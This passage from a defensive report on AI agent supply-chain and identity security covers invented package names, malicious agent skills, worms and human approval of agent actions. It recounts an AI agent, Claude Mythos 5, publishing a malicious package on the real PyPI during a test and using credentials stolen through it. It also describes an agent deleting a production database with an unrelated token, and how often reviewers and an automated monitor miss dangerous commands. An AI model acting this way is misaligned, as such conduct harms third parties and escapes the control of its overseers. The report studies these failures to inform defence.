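| Invented share of package mentions | 5.2% on average for commercial models, 21.7% for open-source ones | 3.6% to 5.0%, depending on the model |
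| Different invented names | 205,474 | 2,282 |

The commercial models have hardly improved on this measure. The one open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well. Churilov used fewer samples, left out weaker open models and excluded more false alarms, which may partly explain the large drop in the number of different names.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of them can reach users of several companies' models at once, although the registries don't let outsiders register some of the names.

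Attackers don't seem to have rushed to register these names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (about 1%) had been registered, at least one of them with malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. He found no difference in registrations between those names and the rest, though his test could have detected only a large effect. He also found that models kept recommending 23 names that had hosted malware, even after the registries had removed it.

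Churilov works alone, and he corrected his earlier rates down by about a fifth. His test had models answer a question in one go. An agent that searches the registry first might avoid most of these mistakes, but nobody has yet shown how often current agents avoid them.

Checking that a package exists is not enough to catch a wrong name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer, and half of the wrong package names they gave already existed on PyPI as lookalikes or low-quality packages. An agent that checked only for existence would have accepted them. Some of the prompts were deliberate bait, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to ordinary work.

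At least one invented package name has reached working agents. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered `react-codeshift` before an attacker did. A model had apparently blended the name from two real packages. AI-written instructions had already spread it to 237 code repositories, according to Xygeni, and agents were trying to run the package.

### Malicious software aimed at agents

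Choosing a package by its correct name offers no protection if an attacker can publish under that name. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents, on PyPI. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* reports that the package has more than 192,000 downloads a month. PyPI quarantined the first version, but the attacker still had publishing access and uploaded the second. None of the security companies that analysed the attack explains how the attacker got that access.

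The framework worked as usual, so a developer had no reason to suspect it. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it, and it ran even for programs that didn't use the framework. It collected cloud, registry and code-hosting credentials and inspected the settings of up to 300 other running programs. A developer who installed the framework to build one small agent could therefore expose credentials used by other programs on the machine.

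The code also requested new tokens from cloud services. Build systems, which automatically compile, test and often publish a project's code, commonly have standing permission to do this. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, says such a build system is itself a credential. Replacing the stored passwords would not cancel a newly issued token, though nobody has confirmed that the attacker obtained one this way.

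Agents also install skills, which are files of instructions for a task. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. An attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published the copies under a similar name. The copies were harmless when first published on 5 July 2026.

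On 11 July the attacker changed the setup instructions so that an agent following them would run a program that stole credentials. The skills kept their names and growing install counts, and appeared on the site's trending list. Vercel and GitHub removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

By then the counters showed more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity warns that this total combines installs of several skills and doesn't count unique users. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six listed skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, so people or programs were probably installing the whole set at once. The final total may therefore represent fewer than 300,000 installations of the set, and the number of victims could be far smaller.

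The same attacker put similar malware in two ordinary packages on PyPI. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills lasted 22 days after he changed them. Package scanners look for suspicious code, whereas the harmful part of a skill can be a few lines of setup advice in a secondary file.

Training models to ignore instructions in outside text also helps less with skills, because a skill is useful only if the agent follows it. Unit 42 says that installing a malicious skill gives the skill complete control over the agent's identity, including its logged-in sessions. That is accurate for an agent that runs without a sandbox, but a firm can restrict what the agent's tools do, regardless of what the skill contains.

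TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills. Removing a skill from the registry doesn't delete the copies on users' machines, so users have to delete those themselves.

### Stolen publishing rights

An attacker who steals a maintainer's publishing credentials can use one infected machine to infect thousands more. *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) describes a chain of such thefts in March 2026. It began on 19 March, when a group called TeamPCP compromised the component that many projects use to run Trivy, a security scanner, in their build systems. The scanner ran alongside the projects' credentials, which the attackers stole in bulk.

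One of those projects was LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. On 24 March, TeamPCP used LiteLLM's stolen PyPI credentials to publish versions that stole more credentials. Telnyx, another Python package, was also compromised three days later. LiteLLM's users were exposed because LiteLLM had trusted a security tool. Desimone blames the spread on victims' failure to replace stolen credentials quickly enough. They had five days to do so between the first two attacks.

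The Shai-Hulud family of malware automates this chain. It is a worm, meaning it spreads by itself. It searches each machine it reaches for publishing credentials, then uses them to release infected versions of the victim's packages.

SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives the count for the first wave. An SC Media roundup and an OpenSourceMalware episode summary cover May and June 2026. The August figures come from an SC Media commentary, *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*.

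| Wave | Packages affected |
|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | 195 |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Over 170 |
| Miasma, June 2026 | 32 from Red Hat at first, over 80 within days |
| Shai-Hulud, August 2026 | Over 1,280 within hours |

These waves may not all have the same author. TeamPCP publicly released the code of Mini Shai-Hulud, and OpenSourceMalware describes Miasma as the first confirmed use of that code in a real attack. TeamPCP hasn't claimed credit for Miasma, so it isn't clear who was behind it.

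The August wave began with one hijacked GitHub account, that of the maintainer of keyv, a library with about 127 million weekly downloads. It then spread mostly through build systems, which install packages automatically and, in many cases, hold tokens that let them publish without a person present. According to the commentary, no human attacker took part in the spread.

An ordinary script can copy a token and publish a package without an AI agent, but agents lead to more package installations on the machines of people who hold publishing rights. Golan Myers of Bloom, quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), describes a hypothetical case in which an agent on a popular maintainer's machine installs a compromised package, whose code then infects the maintainer's own packages. Each of these steps has happened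 separately.

The May and June malware also exploited the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor, which could let it run again later. The Cline compromise also involved stolen publishing rights. After attackers hijacked the Nx package, the credentials they stole gave access to a victim's cloud systems.

### An agent that published its own package

An agent can also harm a registry's users without stealing anyone's publishing rights. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 did so during a test that asked it to break into an invented company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions described a simulation, but this was one of the misconfigured tests that connected Claude to the real internet.

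The agent, Mythos 5, found instructions in the invented company's documents that told new developers to install a Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI. Mythos 5 reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's systems would install it. It then opened an account on the real PyPI and published a malicious package. Slopsquatting also exploits wrong package names that nobody has registered, but here the name came from a document.

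The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new PyPI packages to check them for malware. The package took credentials from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security systems then removed the package.

The 15 systems included automated scanners, according to Anthropic, so the count doesn't show that 15 developers fell for the name. Nobody outside the test had a reason to want a fictional company's made-up package. The scanner's owner also made an older kind of mistake by giving a machine that runs suspicious code access to valuable credentials.

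Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026. Anthropic considers the incident closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but concedes that the lengths the agent went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

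That judgement favours Anthropic, but the facts partly support it, since the instructions were false and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The security company suffered the same harm whatever the agent believed.

Nobody had given Mythos 5 a credential for PyPI. A narrow token limits what an agent can do in the firm's own systems, but almost anyone can open an account on a public registry. To keep an agent from publishing there, a firm has to block its network route to the registry's upload service.

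### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Pinning means recording the exact version of each package a project uses, usually with a fingerprint of its contents, so that every later installation fetches the same files. An agent working from a list that pinned `agent-framework` at 1.26.0, the last clean version, would not have installed the malicious versions.

Pinning a dependency to a fixed version doesn't protect against a malicious package that an agent adds for the first time. If the agent invents a package name that an attacker has registered, the pin gives everyone on the team the attacker's code. Pinning a package while its current version is malicious also keeps that version in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports this risk with a package called `dforge-mcp` and says investigators advised treating a pin to the malicious version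 as a warning sign in itself.

Skills would also benefit from being pinned to their contents. A copy pinned on 5 July would have stayed harmless, whereas users who fetched the skill by name got whatever the attacker later published under that name.

Projects have to update eventually, and waiting until a release is at least, say, a day old makes that safer. The published cases suggest how long to wait.

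| Malicious release | Time |
|---|---|
| `dforge-mcp` | Latest version for about 36 minutes |
| Mythos 5's package | Available for about an hour |
| The skill attacker's two PyPI packages | Spotted within one and two hours |
| The Paperclip skills | Removed 22 days after they turned malicious |

A 24-hour wait would have blocked `dforge-mcp` and Mythos 5's package. It might not have blocked the skill attacker's two packages, because PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July, days after researchers had reported them. To block those, an installer would also have had to check a public list of known malicious packages. The wait would have done little against the skills themselves. The table includes only attacks that somebody caught, so it probably overstates how well waiting works.

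Technical blogger Stéphane Robert reports that pnpm, an alternative to npm's installation program, has imposed a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. npm has offered a wait since February, but it is off by default.

Bad releases can still be noticed if everyone waits to install them, because much of the detection comes from automated tools that don't need a victim. Desimone's program downloads each new version of a popular package, compares it with the old one without running either, and asks a language model whether the change looks malicious. It caught a compromised release of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, three days after he built it. He had seen no false alarms by then, but three days is a very short trial.

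A better objection is that waiting also delays security fixes. When a fix closes a hole that attackers are already using, someone has to be able to skip the wait. An agent shouldn't have that power, because it may use it whenever the newest version would help it finish a task.

### Approved mirrors

The insurance firm could go further and run a mirror, an internal registry that holds only versions it has approved. Its agents would install packages from the mirror and have no access to the public registries. An invented package name would produce an error even if an attacker had registered it, and a malicious release would be kept out unless somebody approved it. Paulsen recommends this, along with temporary build machines, credentials that expire within an hour and a block on unapproved outgoing connections.

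Of the defences here, a mirror does the most to limit an agent's freedom to choose its own packages, but it also takes the most work. Even if most of the 350 installations a month on a developer's machine are repeats, agents will keep requesting new packages, and a slow approval queue gives both developers and agents a reason to bypass the mirror. Some firms avoid the queue by letting the mirror fetch anything an agent requests, which speeds up downloads but doesn't check whether the packages are safe.

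An agent can bypass a mirror without using a package registry. The malicious Paperclip skills contained instructions to avoid the official package and get the software from the attacker's code repository. To prevent this, the firm would also have to restrict access to code-hosting sites and skill registries, which is awkward because developers need them.

Agents should also have no right to write to the mirror. That right let OpenAI's agents turn its private registry into a message board.

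### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of where and how a package was built. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes it as proof of a package's source and build environment. Someone who steals a publishing token and uploads a package from a laptop can't produce a valid record naming the project's real build system, so an installer that requires such a record will reject the package.

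Attackers have responded by using the real build system. The poisoned releases of `keyv` carried valid provenance in August 2026, and so did `dforge-mcp` in September. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports the same of the Red Hat packages in June. In each case the attacker controlled an account that could change the project or trigger a release, so the provenance record was accurate. The SC Media commentary likens relying on provenance here to treating a check of custody as a check of intent.

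Provenance remains useful after an attack. The record for `dforge-mcp` is still public and identifies the exact change the attacker made, so investigators know where to start. But an agent deciding whether to install a package shouldn't treat a valid record as evidence that the code is safe.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing is designed to replace long-lived publishing tokens, which an agent could find in a file or a worm could copy, with credentials that expire within minutes. A maintainer tells the registry which code repository, and which release process within it, may publish a package. When that process runs, the build system obtains a signed identity token, which the registry exchanges for a short-lived publishing credential.

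This is a clear improvement over npm's older tokens, which could last indefinitely. npm revoked those in December 2025, but The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) notes that developers could still create 90-day tokens that skip the second login factor. Gooding reports that npm began phasing out the most sensitive uses of these 90-day tokens in July 2026.

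With trusted publishing, the code repository controls who may publish a package. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated `dforge-mcp`, found that for this package "push access was publish access". Anyone who could change the main copy of the code could also make a release. A firm might give a coding agent permission to edit a project but withhold the publishing token, without realizing that the edit permission is enough to publish.

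The blog Adventures in Nodeland similarly complains that trusted publishing checks who published a package but not whether that person meant to. The OpenJS Foundation has called npm's version promising but not yet ready for critical packages. Some gaps around trusted publishing have since closed. For example, GitHub has restricted less trusted jobs from altering the cache they share with release jobs, which was the attack route Khan had found at Cline.

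In October 2026 Bloom disclosed a flaw in the check. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, but npm initially recorded only the repository's name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could claim the old name and publish the package without stealing anything.

The flaw affected only packages that nobody had yet published from the named repository, because the first successful release tied the arrangement to the permanent number. Bloom still found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month in total, or an average of only several hundred each. Bloom demonstrated the attack on packages it controlled and doesn't know whether anyone used it on a real target.

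Provenance records wouldn't have reliably exposed such an attack. The malicious release would carry a valid record naming the attacker's repository, which now sat at the project's old address. A careful user might notice that the project had moved, but an agent comparing the record with old documentation could find that the addresses matched.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. New arrangements now expire unless the maintainer publishes successfully within 48 hours. Help Net Security notes that GitHub hasn't made clear whether it also secured older arrangements that had already been used to publish. Bloom says npm's equivalent for GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same weakness.

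GitHub has also added a step that addresses unintended releases more directly. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a maintainer can stage a release and approve it only after a malware scan has finished. A thief with access to the code but not to the maintainer's npm account would be unable to approve the release. A coding agent should also be unable to, unless it is running in a browser where the maintainer has already logged in.

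## Why does trust in service accounts fail when an agent uses them?

Programs that run unattended, such as build systems, backups and nightly reports, usually log in with a service account. Priya's firm has one named `claims-sync`, which copies new claims into a reporting database every night. The engineer who created it gave it an administrator role because that was the quickest way to get the copying to work. Nobody worried about this, since the program only copied claims. If the firm now lets an agent use `claims-sync`, the account will still have administrator rights, but most of the reasons for trusting it will no longer apply.

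### Why firms trust service accounts

An opinion column in SC Media argues that fixed credentials were acceptable when a service did only what its developers coded it to do. This argument combines several reasons for trusting a service, and an agent doesn't remove all of them.

| Reason for trust | With a fixed program | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know what it will do | They can read the code | It chooses its own steps |
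| Broad rights look harmless | It never uses a right that its code doesn't call on | It may use any right that helps with the task |
| Theft should stand out | It makes the same requests at the same times | Its requests vary with the task |
| Nobody is present to supply a second login factor | True at 2 a.m. | Also true at 2 a.m. |

The last reason still applies, because an agent working overnight can't type in a code from someone's phone either. But firms could tolerate the lack of this check partly because the program was predictable. The agent runs on a known machine, so the firm can still refuse the account's key when a request comes from anywhere else.

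### Whose action was it?

Suppose three agents share `claims-sync` with the old copying job, and forty claims handlers use those agents. If a claim is changed overnight, the log lists `claims-sync` as the account but doesn't show whether the copying job made the change, an agent made it on its own initiative, or a handler asked an agent to make it. The SC Media column says firms should be able to find out with a simple database query which agent acted for which user and who authorized it.

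The column gives no figures on how common the problem is, but the figures on shared API keys cited by Otsuka and colleagues suggest that it isn't rare. OpenAI similarly gave many test runs the same registry credential.

Sharing an account can also let users see records they aren't allowed to see. Suppose each handler may open claims only from her own region. An agent that serves all forty handlers through one account needs access to every region. When a handler in Leeds asks about a claim in Cardiff, the claims system checks the permissions of `claims-sync`, which may read everything, and returns the file to the agent. Only the agent's judgement about who is asking can then keep the file from her. A fixed program could have the same flaw, but an engineer could write the regional check into its code and test it.

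### Rights that the old program never used

As an administrator, `claims-sync` can create new accounts. The copying job has no instruction to do that, so for years this permission mattered only if somebody stole the key. An agent told to repair a failed copy might create an account to get the copy finished. At PocketOS, an agent deleted a database using a token created for managing web addresses.

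An intrusion in 2025 shows how much access such unused rights can give an outsider. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes the case, which Google's incident-response company Mandiant investigated. The intruders, whom Google calls UNC6426, appear to have been people using ordinary hacking tools, so the case is evidence about the accounts, not about how an agent would use them.

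On 24 August 2025, an unidentified group put malicious code into Nx, a popular npm package. The group got in through a vulnerable automated workflow on GitHub (The Hacker News, 2026). An employee of the victim company then opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, and the plugin's automatic update ran the malicious code. That code prompted a language model tool on the machine to list files likely to contain settings and keys. It also stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it in a public repository.

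Someone used the token on the company's GitHub account later that day. Two days after the theft, UNC6426 began exploring the account with Nord Stream, an open-source tool. Nord Stream adds a pipeline (an automatic series of build steps) that reveals the secrets the build system gives it. The tool exposed the credentials of a GitHub service account.

The company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud was set up to accept identities checked by GitHub, an arrangement called federation. As in npm's trusted publishing, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying a build job. AWS checks the statement against any conditions the company has set, then gives the job temporary credentials for a role, which is a set of rights that a program can take on. The company stores no AWS key for a thief to copy, but AWS can't verify whether the person behind the job is an employee.

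UNC6426 used the service account to get credentials for a role named `Github-Actions-CloudFormation`. CloudFormation is an AWS service that sets up servers and other resources from a template. This role could also create new roles, so the intruders submitted a template that only created one with full administrator rights. They went from a stolen token to control of the cloud in under 72 hours.

| What the intruders gained | Trust decision that allowed it |
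|---|---|
| A developer's GitHub token | The company let an editor plugin update itself and run code |
| Access to the company's GitHub | One personal token could reach well beyond the developer's current project |
| A service account's credentials | The build system gave secrets to a newly added pipeline |
| Temporary credentials for a cloud role | AWS accepted a job because GitHub vouched for it |
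| Full administrator rights | The company let a deployment role create more powerful roles |

Google criticizes the broad token and the overly permissive role. The other decisions can be inferred from the sequence.

The intruders copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private code repositories public. The company noticed three days after the first compromise and contained the intrusion quickly. For about two of those days, the stolen token was in a public repository and UNC6426 hadn't started exploring. Revoking the token then would have closed this route into the cloud. An attacker's agent might have started exploring sooner, leaving the company less time to revoke it.

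A coding agent that can edit the company's pipeline can add a build step that uses any right the deployment role has, even if the agent's own credential grants no AWS permissions. The company may have thought the role was safe because the pipeline used it only for ordinary templates, but the agent can change how the pipeline uses it.

Google Cloud recommends letting deployment accounts update existing resources but not create roles or new collections of resources. The limit on roles matters more, because an update can also add a role. Google also recommends a tool that compares the rights an account holds with those it uses and suggests which to remove. A few months of logs are a good guide to the rights a nightly copying job needs, but a weaker guide for an agent, because its task may be different the next day.

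### Accounts that outlive their purpose

When an employee leaves the insurance firm, the personnel department tells the IT staff to close her account. Nobody sends such a notice for a program. The `claims-sync` account and its key could keep working after the engineer who created the account had left and the firm had stopped using the reporting database. Google Cloud describes an intruder who got into a company in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 incident at a password-management provider.

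In the largest count of leaked credentials, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the company found 28.65 million new secrets, such as passwords and API keys, in code that people made public on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian searches for known key formats and uses machine learning to classify secrets that have no standard format. For the 2026 report, it improved its filter for false alarms and reprocessed its data back to 2021 to make the years comparable.

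GitGuardian has a commercial interest in a large total, and its report ends with an offer of a free trial. The number of public commits, or saved sets of code changes, also grew by 42.7% over the same period, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Some of the secrets in the total no longer worked when GitGuardian found them.

GitGuardian's retest of old secrets is more relevant to service accounts. In January 2026, it rechecked credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked. One of its headings applies this figure to all secrets leaked in 2022, but the retest covered only those confirmed as working that year. Among customers of its governance product, who aren't a random sample of firms, long-lived secrets made up 60.4% of the problems it flagged.

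Agents add to the number of credentials that can leak. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81%, and 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol. It also reports that 3.2% of commits co-written with Claude Code leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all commits. The 3.2% looks slightly too high, because a yearly average can't exceed its highest month, which GitGuardian puts at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working without the tool.

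An agent searching a machine for a way to finish its task may find many secrets. GitGuardian analysed data that a wave of the Shai-Hulud worm had stolen from 6,943 machines, 59% of them build machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets according to the text of GitGuardian's report, but 44% according to the counts on its website.

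### The Drift thefts

In August 2025, thieves used standing access of this kind against hundreds of companies. Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. According to The Record, Salesloft said an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June, and later reached Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

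*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) traces the use of stolen Drift tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves exported large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched it for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

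The chatbot's tokens worked without the chatbot, so nobody had to manipulate it. Customers had approved a program that kept track of sales conversations, and the same approval let a thief export whole tables of records. Narrower grants did limit some of the damage. Larsen and colleagues report that the thieves also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but they could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

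### What workload identity proves

Long-lived secrets can leak and keep working for years, so a firm can try to replace them with workload identity. This is a credential issued to a running program after a system checks which program it is and where it runs. SPIFFE, a set of open standards for workload identity, defines short-lived identity documents that programs can show to one another, and SPIRE is software that implements the standards.

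Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, gives the example of a payments program. An administrator registers the name `spiffe://acme.com/billing/payments` and lists the conditions for getting it. The program must run on a machine in a certain group, in the part of the system reserved for payments, under a particular service account, and from one exact software image (a packaged copy of the program). The check then works as follows:

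1. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider. SPIRE calls this helper an agent, though it has nothing to do with AI.
2. The server sends the helper the names that programs on that machine may receive, with the conditions for each.
3. The payments program starts and asks the helper for an identity. It doesn't need a password or token to ask.
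4. The helper asks the operating system and the software that manages the machine's programs what is making the request, and compares the answers with the conditions.
5. If they match, the helper generates a key and the server signs a certificate with the program's name. By default the certificate lasts an hour.

This removes the kind of stored password that GitGuardian keeps finding in public code. It would also let Priya's firm give the copying job and the claims agent different names, so that anyone reading the log could tell them apart. But fifty copies of the claims agent would all meet the same conditions and get the same name unless the firm registered them separately.

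For a fixed program, knowing the exact software image comes close to knowing what the program will do. If engineers have reviewed the image, the certificate shows that the reviewed code is running. An agent's image contains the loop and the tools, but the task arrives later as text. The model may also run on a supplier's servers, which the certificate doesn't cover. The claims agent gets the same certificate whether it is looking for missing estimates or following instructions in a stranger's email.

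SPIFFE wasn't designed to solve this. Vega describes the projects as handling only authentication and leaving access decisions to other software. Identra's *What is SPIFFE?*, a vendor's glossary entry, adds that the identity does not record which user the agent is working for. A service that receives it can confirm that the claims agent is calling, but needs something else to find out that Priya asked the agent to call.

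### When an intruder can request the next token

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy elsewhere, but an intruder who controls the machine can request new ones. The payments program can get a certificate without a password, so malicious code running inside it can too.

An intruder who stays for three days can obtain 72 one-hour certificates in a row, much as an agent with a refresh token can keep renewing its access. The certificate's short lifetime then does little to limit the exposure, which depends on how soon someone removes the intruder. The malicious release of Microsoft's `agent-framework` package also requested new cloud tokens from the machines it infected.

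Google Cloud's report describes a theft in which intruders got around the expiry time on a stolen token. UNC4899, Google's name for a group linked to North Korea, had entered the systems of a company whose customers held cryptocurrency. The group altered the company's build platform so that service account tokens appeared in the logs, and obtained the token of a highly privileged account. It used that token to enter a sensitive part of the network and install a backdoor, which kept its access open after the token would have expired.

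From there, UNC4899 reached a program that managed customer accounts and found a database password in its settings. The group used the password to change the login details of several high-value accounts, including the seeds that generate their second-factor codes, and withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency. The token's short lifetime had slowed the intruders less than it should have, and the database password did not expire.

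If someone took over the machine that runs Priya's claims agent, the firm would have to disconnect the machine or delete the agent's registration from the identity server. Waiting for the current certificate to expire wouldn't help as long as the machine could request another. Even after the firm deleted the registration, an existing certificate might work until it expired, as Priya's access tokens can.

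## How much can human approval and review catch?

A certificate can't show whether an agent's call makes sense, so Priya's firm could ask a person to judge that. Security writers call this keeping a "human in the loop", which can mean approving an action before the agent takes it, watching the agent while it runs, or reviewing its work afterwards.

### Before, during and after

All of these jobs take time, context and the power to stop something, but in different forms.

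| | Time available | Context needed | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | As long as the agent can wait | What the action will do and what the user asked for | Refuse the action |
| Watching during a run | Often only seconds | A live view that a person can follow | Pause the agent or cut off its access |
| Review afterwards | Hours or days | A full record of what the agent did | Undo the action, if that is possible |

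At PocketOS, an approver could have stopped the deletion if the request had shown that the volume held the live database. Someone watching the agent would have had nine seconds to intervene, and someone reading the log the next morning would have been too late to prevent the deletion.

Time and power don't help a person who misreads the situation, as OpenAI's on-call staff apparently did with the alert of 27 June. Approvers can also lack context because requests reach them one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) covers actions that look acceptable individually but are forbidden in combination. For example, Priya's agent may export the claims list and may email contractors, but it may not email the list to a contractor. A request to approve the email should therefore show her what is in the attachment.

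### The reviewer's day

Suppose the firm's agents send Priya 1,000 approval requests a day.

| Time per request | Total per day |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| 2 minutes | 33.3 hours |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18, so eight seconds per action is a realistic pace for human review.

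A reviewer can see in twenty seconds that a reminder is going to the right contractor, but could easily need two minutes to find out whether a storage volume holds live data. At two minutes per request, the firm would need more than four full-time reviewers. The fifty fast agents imagined earlier would take 30,000 actions an hour. Even if they asked for approval for only one action in a thousand, reviewing those requests at two minutes each would occupy one person full time.

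### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a careful reviewer refuses those 30, while a reviewer who refuses 30 at random without reading stops about one harmful request. Both approve 97%. The rate also doesn't prove that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

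To tell the clerks apart, someone has to slip in requests that are known to be harmful. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. The published totals give this breakdown:

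| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89.0%. The two tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 that auto mode missed, but would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%.

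Anthropic published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had a stake in the comparison. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and a developer who might lose her own database would probably read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take extra care.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a clear sign of approval fatigue. But fatigue can't be the whole problem, because testers let most dangerous commands through even early in a session.

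*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that gave them too little information (some reports fall into both groups). The design of the prompts may contribute to these failures. Prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files, so a routine-looking line may start a script whose contents the user never sees. Because every report in the collection involves damage, it can't be used to estimate how often review prevents damage.

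Anthropic reports that when Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about the software's design, not its safety, but they still suggest that people will read something short, infrequent and about their own work.

### Experienced users watch instead

People use automatic approval more as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience used it in over 40%.

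The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for problems.

The reasons people interrupted make this less reassuring. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists. People who interrupt because the work is going badly may also notice danger, but the interruption rate doesn't show that they do. The experienced group may also differ in other ways, since people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before 750 sessions.

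Watching an agent is manageable when its turns are short, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But by early January 2026, the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. Oversight was also less common on harder tasks. When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans had some form of involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

### Reviewing twice as much code

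Software firms have long reviewed work after someone has done it. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and a colleague reads it before it joins the main copy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI, and ten months later developers had roughly reached it.

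| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

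The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or reviewed automatically. Because the total number of pull requests tripled and the share reviewed by humans fell, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

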